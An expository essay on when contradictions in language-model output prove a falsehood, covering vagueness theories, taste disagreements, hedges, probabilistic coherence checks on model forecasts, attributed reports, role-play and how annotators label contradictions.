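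In another system, LP, ½ means "both true and false". Ripley defends a theory of vagueness based on LP, on which each statement about the town is both true and false. This form of dialetheism applies to many more sentences than the few paradoxical ones that dialetheists usually have in mind. As with the liar sentence, the pair then contains a falsehood, but the contradiction doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

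*Contextualists* hold that the cut-off for a vague word can change between uses. A writer might call a town of 60,000 people large after describing a village, but deny that it is large after describing London. Both statements are true if the cut-off is 50,000 for the first and 70,000 for the second. Stating the comparison class doesn't fully prevent such changes, because "large for an English town" has borderline cases too. If the cut-off stays the same, a contextualist who accepts classical logic within one context will agree that one of the statements is false.

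| View | What the pair proves, if we don't know the population |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Exactly one statement is false. |
| Supervaluationist, or Strong Kleene | At least one statement is not true. |
| LP | At least one statement is false, but it may also be true. |
| Contextualist | Nothing, unless both statements use the same standard. |

All four views agree about clear cases. If the town has 900 people, "The town is large" is false by every reasonable standard for English towns. But a judge can't tell from the two sentences whether the town has 900 people or 65,000. Someone has to look up the population first, and the guarantee was meant to make that unnecessary.

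### What people say about a man of middling height

Many philosophers, including Fine, have thought it obvious that nobody can truly call the same man tall and not tall. Alxatib and Pelletier tested whether ordinary speakers agree. They showed 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall. For each man, the students marked four statements as "True", "False" or "Can't tell". The statements came in a different random order on each sheet.

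The borderline man was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm). These were the answers about him:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than rejected it. But the guarantee is about two separate statements, and only 3.9% of the students marked both "He is tall" and "He is not tall" true. Another 63% marked one true and the other false, 21% marked both false, and five students marked one false and answered "Can't tell" to the other. So about 91% called at least one of the two false, which seems to support the guarantee.

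Alxatib and Pelletier give a reason for caution about that figure. While 44.7% of the students said it was false that the man was tall, only 25.0% said it was true that he was not tall, so many rejected a statement without accepting its negation. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "False" was the closest available answer to "not true", which would fit the supervaluationist view that neither statement is true. Four researchers, including Williamson, had explained a similar pattern in a 1999 study by saying that people avoid applying a word when they don't know where its boundary lies. But people who don't know should often answer "Can't tell", and fewer than one in ten of these students did so for either statement.

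Alxatib and Pelletier themselves explain "tall and not tall" by giving "tall" a strong reading, "tall on every sharpening", and a weak one, "tall on at least one sharpening". Listeners expect speakers to be informative, so they normally choose the strong reading, on which a man of medium height is neither tall nor not tall. But "tall and not tall" can't be true of anyone on the strong reading, so listeners switch to the weak one. The phrase then means that the man is tall by some standards and not by others, which is true of a borderline case.

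This explains the 11 students who rejected both separate statements but accepted the combined one. It works less well for the 19 who accepted the combined statement but had marked one part true and the other false. Those 19 were a majority of the 34 students who accepted the combined statement.

Ripley used distances instead of heights and let people rate how much they agreed. He showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square. In the top pair they were as far apart as the screen allowed, and in the bottom pair they touched. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("Disagree") to 7 ("Agree"). Some rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", while others rated a shorter version or one of two "neither near nor not near" versions.

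Average agreement was just above 2 for the top and bottom pairs and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair from the top. These averages understate how strongly individual students agreed, because students disagreed about which pair was borderline. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half the students gave at least one 6 or 7. Seventy-six students' ratings rose towards the middle and then fell. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions should.

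Ripley considers five kinds of explanation.

- The standard for "near" shifts in the middle of the sentence. If "near" worked like "you" or "here", this could happen only when the word occurs twice. But students agreed just as much with "The circle both is and isn't near the square", so a contextualist needs a standard that can shift even when the word occurs once.
- "Is and isn't" is an idiom for "is a borderline case". Ripley asks how such an idiom could have arisen, and why there should be four closely related versions of it.
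- The students made a mistake. No existing theory of such mistakes predicts that people would make them mainly in the middle of the range.
- The sentences are partly true. *Fuzzy* logic allows every degree of truth from 0 to 1, but a contradiction can't be more than half true, so ratings should peak at about 4. Most students went higher.
- The sentences are true, as Ripley himself believes. He then has to explain why agreement wasn't complete, and suggests that Western students have learned to avoid contradictions.

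To support the last suggestion, Ripley cites a study in which Chinese participants accepted "It's raining and it's not raining" about a borderline drizzle more readily than Canadians did. He concludes that the shifting-standard and true-contradiction explanations are the most plausible. He admits that an experiment could hardly tell them apart, because nobody can observe exactly when a person's standard shifts.

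Other researchers have modelled the same answers mathematically. In Égré's model, people perceive a height with some random error and compare it with a personal criterion that can change. *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, by Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, uses the mathematics of quantum theory.

The choice between these theories matters little for a contradiction detector. Under most of them, a person who calls a man "tall and not tall" conveys useful information about his height, so a judge that flagged such a sentence from a model as false would often be wrong. That reading is harder to justify when "he is tall" and "he is not tall" appear several paragraphs apart, because nothing tells the reader that the writer had a borderline case in mind. Neither experiment tested language models, so they don't show how a judge model would treat such pairs.

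### Faultless disagreement

Judgements of taste raise a related problem, even when they involve no borderline cases. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, while Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully. Many people would say that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel calls this a *faultless disagreement*, in which one person believes *p*, another believes not-*p*, and neither is at fault.

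Kölbel then gives an argument that faultless disagreement cannot exist. Suppose Olivia believes *p* and Felicity believes not-*p*. If *p*, then Felicity believes something untrue. If not-*p*, then Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same reasoning guarantees that one of a model's two contradictory statements is false, so the replies to Kölbel's argument also apply to evaluations by a language model.

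A *realist* accepts the argument and holds that one of the two women is wrong about Matisse, even if nobody can discover which. A milder realist adds that both may have reasoned perfectly well. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) similarly argues that there can be moral facts even if people who disagree about them are blameless. Kölbel objects that this is puzzling, since a person who considered all the evidence and reasoned without error would still have a false belief.

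A *contextualist* replies that Olivia and Felicity are each talking about their own taste. "I prefer Matisse" and "I don't prefer Matisse" can both be true when different people say them. Kölbel's counterexample is someone who thinks on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and changes his mind by Wednesday. He will naturally say that his Monday opinion was false. If that opinion had been only about his preference, he would have to say it was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday.

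According to *expressivists* such as A. J. Ayer, "Matisse is better" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. If so, the first premise of the argument for the guarantee fails, because the sentence expresses no proposition that could be false. Later expressivists wanted to keep logical relations between such judgements. Kölbel shows that his argument then works without the word "true", because it needs only the principle that if not-*p*, it is a mistake to believe *p*.

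Kölbel himself is a *relativist*. He thinks that Olivia and Felicity disagree about a single proposition, which is true from one person's perspective and false from another's. On his view, people are mistaken only if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective. In John MacFarlane's version of relativism, whether a claim is true depends on the taste of whoever assesses it, who need not be the speaker. *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste* (Buekens 2009) uses the example of two people who disagree about whether a chili is tasty. Someone who likes the chili can correctly call the denial false, and someone who dislikes it can correctly call the praise false. The guarantee that one of the two statements is false then holds for each reader, but different readers will find different statements false.

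*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) raises an objection to relativism. Disagreement normally gives people some reason to reconsider, but on the relativist's account a faultless disagreement gives them none, so it may not be disagreement.

### Two evaluations by one model

All these replies concern two people, but a contradiction detector compares two statements by one model. Suppose the model writes that a novel is beautiful and, on a second request, that it is not. By Kölbel's rule, a person who believed both at once would be making a mistake, because both can't be true from one perspective, but a person whose perspective had changed between the two statements would not.

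This rule is hard to apply to a language model. Kölbel suggests that whether a person is correct to believe that anchovies are tasty may depend on how that person responds to eating them. A language model doesn't eat, so it is unclear what its perspective would be. A simpler explanation of the two sentences about the novel is that the model learned from reviews expressing both kinds of opinion, and its output varies between them.

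The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about unclear cases such as whether an elevator is a vehicle. It adds that classification programs have trouble when two categories get nearly equal scores. A language model that gives "large" and "small" similar probabilities when describing a town of 65,000 people could likewise write either word, even if it always gave the same population.

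A conflict between two evaluations may reveal an unstable judgement, which matters to anyone who wants the model to grade essays or recommend films. It doesn't reveal a factual error unless there are facts about beauty, as realists hold, and even a realist has no way to check which statement is false. Reports of other people's opinions, however, can be checked. "Critics praised the novel when it appeared" is a claim about what critics wrote, and reviews from the time can show it to be false, although "praised" has borderline cases too.

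### Keeping to dates, names and quantities

The simplest practical response is to look for contradictions only in dates, names and quantities. "He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" are incompatible under every theory of vagueness, because 1955 and 1960 have no borderline cases. This would mean checking ChatGPT's sentence about Freeman's birth and skipping the one that called him renowned.

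Even these predicates are somewhat vague. A town's population depends on where the town ends, and a company may date its founding from its first shop or from its legal registration. Rounded figures need the overlapping-ranges test described earlier. A judge can resolve many of these cases by asking for a definition, but "large" and "successful" have no accepted definition that would settle a disagreement.

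This restriction also makes the detector skip vague statements that are clearly false. For example, "The film was a great success" is false of a film that lost nearly all its money and that critics hated. If the model also wrote that the film was not a success, the detector would ignore the contradiction, even though it proves that one of the statements is false.

Suppose a detector flags 100 pairs of statements as contradictions. Of the 70 pairs that concern dates, names or quantities, 63 are real contradictions. The other 30 depend on vague or evaluative words, and 12 of them are real. Restricting the detector to dates, names and quantities would raise its precision from 75% to 90%, but it would lose 12 of the 75 real contradictions, or 16%. The loss would be much larger in film reviews than in short biographies, since reviews consist largely of evaluations.

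When two statements conflict over a vague word, a detector could still find some errors by asking the generator for the underlying facts. If the statements disagree about whether a town is large, the detector can ask twice for its population. If both answers are 65,000, the statements may differ only over how big a town must be to count as large. If both are 900, the model's own figure is evidence against "large". If one answer is 65,000 and the other 9,000, at least one figure is false, whatever "large" means.

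## Hedged, attributed and withdrawn claims

"He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" can't both be true of one man, but a model can write either sentence without fully asserting it. It may be reporting what someone else said, playing a character, hedging with "probably" or "may", or about to withdraw the claim in the next line. The fifth premise of the argument for the guarantee excludes these cases by requiring the model to assert both statements without reservation. Without that premise, the conflict still shows that at least one of the years is wrong, but not that the model made an error.

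### "May" and "may not"

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably", "may" or "about". "He may have been born in 1955" and "He may not have been born in 1955" are compatible, and anyone who doesn't know the year can accept both. If ◇A means "it may be that A", the first sentence has the form ◇A and the second has the form ◇¬A. The negation of the first is ¬◇A, "He can't have been born in 1955".

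In English, "may not" can mean either "is not allowed to" or "possibly does not". *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, by de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, describes an early program for finding contradictions. In one of its examples, a court "may allow" the winning side its attorney fees, and the winning side "may not recover" them. These sentences conflict because "may not" here means "is not allowed to". The program recognised such conflicts partly from marker words such as "can" and "maybe". If a judge of a language model's statements applied the same rule to "She may have been born in 1912" and "She may not have been born in 1912", it would report a contradiction, although both sentences express the same uncertainty.

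### A plain statement and a hedged one

It is harder to say what follows when only one of the two statements is hedged. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, starts from the observation that "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory. He compares it with a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in the 1940s. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation of Moore's paradox is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence clashes with the act of asserting the first half, not with its content. With B(p) for "I believe that p", the sentence has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), which is not a contradiction and doesn't prove that either half is false.

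Yalcin shows that "might" behaves differently from "I do not know". "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a clear request, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is not. Supposing something doesn't involve asserting it, which suggests that the problem is an inconsistency between the two halves. But in classical logic, if "It is not raining" and "It might be raining" can't both be true, then "It might be raining" entails "It is raining", and anything that might be true is true. Yalcin avoids this absurd result by giving up part of classical logic. On his account the two sentences are inconsistent, but we can't infer from "It might be raining" that "It is not raining" is false.

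Other philosophers keep classical logic and the older view that "It might be raining" describes what somebody's knowledge leaves open. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, try to explain Yalcin's examples on that basis. Schulz, in *Epistemic modals and informational consequence*, objects that Yalcin's logic can't deal with reasoning from uncertain premises. Another objection, which *Suppose Yalcin is wrong about epistemic modals* attributes to Benjamin Schnieder, is that "Suppose it might be raining" sounds odd even with no second clause for it to contradict.

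If a model writes "Freeman was born in 1955" and, on a second request, "Freeman may have been born in 1960", neither view lets a contradiction detector conclude that one of the statements is false. On the older view, both are true if he was born in 1955 and the relevant knowledge doesn't rule out 1960. On Yalcin's view, the statements are inconsistent, but it doesn't follow that one of them is false. The pair does show that the model was less cautious in one place than in the other, which is a reason to check the date. A person can reasonably hold a similar pair of beliefs. *Believing Epistemic Contradictions* gives the example of a burglar who believes that a house is empty and also believes there is some possibility that someone is still inside.

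Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models can distinguish Moore's sentences from contradictions. They completed each of 200 propositions in three ways: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They then asked 12 models whether a speaker who sincerely said each sentence made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly relied on learned information about the paradox. Some named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning. The results are encouraging about how models handle the textbook sentence, but they are weaker evidence about how a judge model would handle a conflict that no philosopher has written about.

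### "Probably"

"Probably A" is a stronger claim than "It may be that A". On the simplest reading, it means that A is more likely than not on the available evidence E, or P(A | E) > ½. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, so "Probably A" and "Probably not A" can't both be true on the same evidence, though they can be on different evidence. For example, a model given only the season may correctly write that Madrid will probably be dry tomorrow and then, after retrieving a weather forecast, that it will probably rain there.

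If a model says both "It will probably rain tomorrow" and "It will probably be dry tomorrow" on the same evidence, it has misjudged that evidence in at least one of them. The next day's weather doesn't show which. If it rains, "It will probably be dry" may still have been true, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and "It will probably rain" may have been a poor judgment that turned out right by luck.

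### Probabilities that don't add up

Suppose a model, answering two separate questions, gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5. Statisticians call these probabilities *incoherent* because they add up to 1.2, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Neither number is false in the way a wrong birth year is, since a forecast of 0.7 allows for both outcomes. But the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that incoherent probabilities are defective in two ways.

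The first concerns betting. If the model treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket that is worth 1 if A is true, and 0.50 for a ticket that is worth 1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model spends 1.20 to get 1 back and loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

The second concerns accuracy. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the sum of the squared errors for A and not-A.

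| Probabilities of A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent pair has the lower error in both cases. More generally, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the total error by e²/2, whether A is true or false. Here e is 0.2, so the reduction is 0.02.

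This is the probabilistic counterpart of the guarantee. We can tell without looking anything up that the model's two numbers are less accurate than they could have been, but this doesn't show that any statement was false. The avoidable inaccuracy may also be small, as it is here, and 0.6 and 0.4 can still be a poor forecast.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued that the risk of losing bets is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. He argued from accuracy instead, claiming that on every reasonable measure of it, any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible circumstance. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that two of Joyce's six axioms about such measures are implausible, and that the argument fails without them. Joyce later conceded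 that he had not justified all his axioms well. The dispute doesn't affect the table, which is plain arithmetic, but it leaves open whether squared error is the right measure.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Incoherence is useful to people who test forecasting models because, unlike accuracy, it can be measured before the outcomes are known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be coherent, the model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, they write, at least one of the two forecasts is "clearly wrong".

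That is correct if each event has a true probability. True probabilities are always coherent, so at least one of the forecasts must differ from the true value. But by this standard almost every forecast is wrong by some fraction of a percent, so the size of an inconsistency matters here, unlike with two birth years. Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 380 questions, scoring inconsistency from 0 to 1 and calling a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

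| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

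(The pair 0.7 and 0.5 misses the first rule by exactly 0.2, so it would fall just short of a strong violation.) When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering. Strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but results on rewording and the last rule did not improve.

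Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could make from it with certainty, if the model's probabilities were prices in a particular kind of automated market. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *b*, the profit in dollars is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

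For 0.7 and 0.5 this gives about 4 cents. Paleka and colleagues count 1 cent or more as a violation, and 0.5 and 0.6 give roughly 1 cent. By that standard o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposite events for 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because Fluri and colleagues used a much more lenient threshold when they tested GPT-4.

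Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. They acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks but is useless as a forecaster.

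Results from newer models depend on how researchers ask the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to about 1, and on whether, for instance, a bitcoin price above $220,000 never gets a higher probability than a price above $200,000. Both measures compare outcomes of a single event, and a model given all the outcomes together can make their probabilities consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues instead gave related questions separately to GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The squared gap between 1 and the summed probabilities of an event and its opposite averaged 0.047, so a typical gap was about 0.22. By the formula above, about 0.023 of the squared error for each pair was avoidable.

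Several programs can also be incoherent together even when each is coherent alone. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialist programs that were each assigned a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest IPO of an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.5. Each program was consistent on its own, so the avoidable error belongs to the system that combined their answers.

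Repairing incoherent forecasts can spoil a correct one, just as deleting the conflict about *Black Mirror* removed a true statement. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger margin can't be more likely, and the smallest change that fixes this is to set both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong. The total squared distance from the truth still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Kotawala gives a proof that moving to the nearest coherent forecasts always reduces this total if the questions have the assumed logical relation. If they don't, the repair can increase the error.

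In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, such a repair removed all the measured inconsistency but reduced forecasting error by only 2.8%. A model they trained to reconcile related forecasts reduced the error by 9.3% when it could read the reasoning behind each forecast, but by only 2.7% when it could not. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling evidence, and incoherence accounts for only a small part of the error in the original forecasts.

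### A text that admits to errors

The logician David Makinson described the *preface paradox* in 1965. A careful author believes every claim in her book. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

Suppose the book contains 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. With 459 claims, the chance of an error is over 99%, and the author has at least as much reason to believe the preface as to believe any single claim in the book. (If the claims are not independent, the chance of an error among 100 claims could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.) These probabilities are coherent. The paradox arises only if we turn them into plain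 beliefs and require those beliefs to be consistent. Philosophers disagree about whether to drop that requirement or to deny that the author fully believes every claim.

The guarantee does apply to the book together with its preface. If all 100 claims are true, then the preface is wrong that one of them is false, so at least one of the 101 statements is false. But this is true whatever the book is about, and the false statement may be the one in the preface, so the contradiction gives no information about the claims. A judge that compares statements two at a time will not find the contradiction, because each claim is compatible with the preface as long as some other claim is false.

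Disclaimers on chatbots are usually weaker. "This answer may contain mistakes" is compatible with an answer that has none, so it doesn't contradict the answer. Such a disclaimer also doesn't hedge every sentence it accompanies. If it did, an author could avoid ever being wrong by adding a preface. So if the answer gives two different birth years for one man, at least one of them is still an error, even though the reader was warned.

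### Reports of what others said

In July 2005, police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, at Stockwell underground station after mistaking him for a suspected bomber. De Marneffe's *Finding contradictions in text* discusses two news reports about what he wore and how he entered the station. One cites eyewitnesses who said he wore a padded jacket and jumped over the turnstile. According to the other, leaked documents suggest that he wore a light denim jacket and walked in casually.

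Both sentences can be true, even though the witnesses and the documents can hardly both be right, because neither sentence states what de Menezes wore. The first is true if eyewitnesses said what it attributes to them, and the second is true if the documents suggest what it attributes to them. A model that wrote both might have summarised its sources accurately.

De Marneffe's annotation rules still count the pair as a contradiction. She defends this with another example, in which John thinks he is incompetent and his boss believes that John is not being given a chance. She wants a program to detect this disagreement, even though "logically the two sentences can both be true". That makes sense for an intelligence analyst, who needs to know when sources disagree, but less sense for someone looking for hallucinations, because removing one of the two reports about the jacket would make the text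 less informative without making it more accurate.

The choice of verb affects what the writer is committed to. "Witnesses said that he wore a padded jacket" leaves open whether he did. "The documents revealed that he wore a denim jacket" commits the writer to the denim jacket and is wrong if he wore something else. A model that changes "suggest" to "revealed" in a summary turns a report into its own assertion. A program that splits a text into short claims can do the same if it drops "witnesses said", which would create a contradiction about the jacket that the model never made.

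Attributions can also contradict each other directly. If a model writes that a man's obituary gives his year of birth as 1955, and later that the same obituary gives it as 1960, at least one of the statements is false unless the obituary gives both years. This is true regardless of when the man was born.

### Role-play, supposition and quotation

A user may ask a model to play someone who believes that the Earth is flat, and then, in another conversation, ask it for help with geography homework. If the model writes "The Earth is flat" in the first conversation and "The Earth is round" in the second, the two propositions contradict each other and the first is false. But the model has not made an error, because the user knew it was playing a character.

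Supposition is common in mathematics. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, a model might write "Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b have no common factor", and show a few lines later that a and b are both even. These two statements contradict each other, which shows that the supposition was false, as the model set out to prove. A judge that flagged the contradiction as an error by the model would be wrong.

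Quotations raise a similar problem. In 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", although Harry Truman had won the presidential election. A history essay can quote the headline and report the result without saying anything false.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that language models can tell assertion from other uses of a sentence. In one of their tests, a pupil, Robin, has to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads, "The side gate is closed", and adds, "but I don't believe that." This is one of Moore's sentences, but it makes sense here because Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed. Models that reasoned before answering accepted it 53 percentage points more often on average than when Robin asserted the whole sentence. For an ordinary sentence, the classroom setting raised acceptance by only 6 points. Without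 reasoning, the increases were 40 points for the Moore sentence and 15 for the ordinary one.

A judge can use this ability only if it has the context. If it receives just the two sentences about the Earth, without the request to play a character, it cannot determine that the first was not an assertion. Zheng and colleagues tested single speakers, not pairs of conflicting statements, so their results don't show how often judge models would get such cases right.

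Philosophers debate whether a language model can assert anything at all. If it can't, the fifth premise is never strictly satisfied. But the guarantee doesn't need that notion of assertion. An encyclopedia-style text presents its sentences as fact, and a reader who accepts a wrong birth year is misinformed whether or not the program performed a speech act. The same question arises about belief. If a language model has no beliefs, "I don't believe that" is true whenever the model writes it, and Moore's sentence is true whenever its factual claim is true.

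### Corrections

Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1955. Sorry, that was wrong. He was born in 1960." At least one of the two years must be false. The correction doesn't change that, but it shows which statement the model has withdrawn.

A detector should flag this if it is meant to measure how often a model produces falsehoods, since a false statement counts even if the model later corrects it. It should not flag this if it is meant to check whether the final answer is reliable, because the answer now gives only one year. The same applies to the model that named Atlanta's former mayor in 2025, if it withdraws that answer after its web search.

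A correction doesn't prove that the first statement was false. The model may have been right at first and changed its answer because the user objected. Both statements may also be wrong, as with Freeman's two birth years. But a correction does show which statement the model has withdrawn. If the model later gives a different year without referring to the first, it has withdrawn neither, so both assertions stand.

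In Mündler and colleagues' pipeline, the generator writes the second sentence without access to the first, so the second can't be a correction.

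## When people and models wrongly see a contradiction

The sixth premise of the argument for the guarantee is that the judge's Yes is correct. A Yes can be correct by one definition of "contradiction" and wrong by another. The guarantee holds only for two propositions that cannot both be true, but researchers who build collections of labelled sentence pairs have usually asked their annotators to label a weaker relation, and a program trained on those labels learns that relation instead.

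### "Extremely unlikely" instead of impossible

The weaker definition goes back at least to *Finding Contradictions in Text*, a 2008 conference paper by de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning. They reject the strict definition of a contradiction because it misses many pairs that people would call contradictory. They look instead for sentences that are "extremely unlikely to both be true at the same time". By this definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although, as they note, each could have sold a boat to the other.

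Under her guidelines, annotators apply the definition by deciding whether two passages, if they appeared in documents from the same time, would be very unlikely to both be true. They also assume that compatible noun phrases refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence against it, so they treat "a woman" in each text as the same woman and two mentions of "Thursday" as the same day. They treat overlapping descriptions as referring to one event, but may drop this assumption for events that happen often. One of her examples pairs a suicide bombing in Mosul with a car bombing south of Baghdad, each of which killed five people, and she doesn't count the pair as a contradiction.

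De Marneffe labels all of the following pairs contradictory.

| First text | Second text | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| A ferry collision claimed at least 28 lives. | 100 or more people lost their lives in a ferry sinking. | More than 100 people died, which is also "at least 28". |
| An explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians. | An investigation has found 28 confirmed dead so far. | The investigators hadn't yet confirmed every death. |
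| Jennifer Hawkins is 21 years old. | Jennifer Hawkins is 20 years old. | Her birthday fell between the two reports. |

In each of the first two pairs, both statements could be true even if they describe the same event. If both ferry reports describe one disaster, "at least 28" and "100 or more" can both be true, and it is normal for a death toll to rise from one report to the next.

These labels suit the program that de Marneffe wanted to build, which would, for example, show voters where candidates disagree. Someone who reads both ferry reports wants to know that the numbers differ so much, and a false alarm wastes only a minute or two of their time. But someone who uses the guarantee doesn't intend to look further, so the label itself has to rule out both statements being true.

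It is a mistake to treat "extremely unlikely" as nearly as good as "impossible" and conclude that a loose contradiction proves a falsehood with, say, 98% certainty. The chance that both statements are true changes once somebody has made them. Suppose that when a boat changes hands between Sally and John, there is a 49% chance that only Sally sold one, a 49% chance that only John did, and a 2% chance that each sold one to the other. Two independent sources each report one sale, one by Sally and the other by John. If only one sale took place, each source names it correctly 95% of the time. If both took place, each source picks one at random.

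- Both sales took place, and the sources picked different ones: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- Only one sale took place, and one source got it wrong: 2 × 0.49 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.047.

The chance that both reports are true is therefore 0.005 out of 0.052, or about 10%, up from 2%. If the sources are right 99% of the time, it rises to 34%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more reliable the sources are, the more likely it is that two loosely contradictory statements are both true. If the statements strictly contradict each other, the chance that both are true is zero however reliable the sources are.

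### How far people agree on the label

If the label depends on what seems likely, people with different expectations will disagree about it. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 sentence pairs from NLI datasets. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings fell into more than one group, so the average represented people's opinions poorly. The disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings or gave people more context, which suggests that careless annotators were not the main cause.

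ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset by Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and its successor. The researchers chose pairs on which the original five annotators had split three to two, so the amount of disagreement isn't typical. Models of that time were almost always right on pairs where people turned out to agree, but hardly better than guessing on pairs where people were most divided.

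Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes and some from different reasonable readings. VariErr, a 2024 dataset that de Marneffe helped to build, is meant to separate the two. Annotators gave reasons for their labels on 500 pairs, then judged whether each reason, including their own, was valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason probably made a mistake the first time. A minority label is more likely to reflect a reasonable reading if other annotators accept the reason for it.

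A judge that noticed when a sentence has two readings could avoid many false contradictions. In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues tested this skill with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 examples in which ambiguity can change the label. When they prompted GPT-4 to write out the possible readings, crowdworkers accepted only 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of the readings in the dataset. Newer models may well do better.

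Agreement is much higher in some studies that focus on contradictions. Mündler and colleagues had one annotator label all of their sentence pairs and two others label half each. Agreement was 0.89 and 0.83, on the usual scale where 1 is perfect. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, planted contradictions in artificial legal documents and found similar agreement, 0.91 for pairs of statements within one document and 0.83 for pairs from two documents.

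But high agreement doesn't show that the annotators applied a strict definition, because they may share an assumption that is false. Two people who both assume that Ron Ridenhour went to Vietnam only once will agree that a sentence giving 1967 contradicts one giving 1968. Mündler and colleagues write that labelling self-contradictions required no external knowledge, yet nobody can tell from the two sentences how many times he was deployed.

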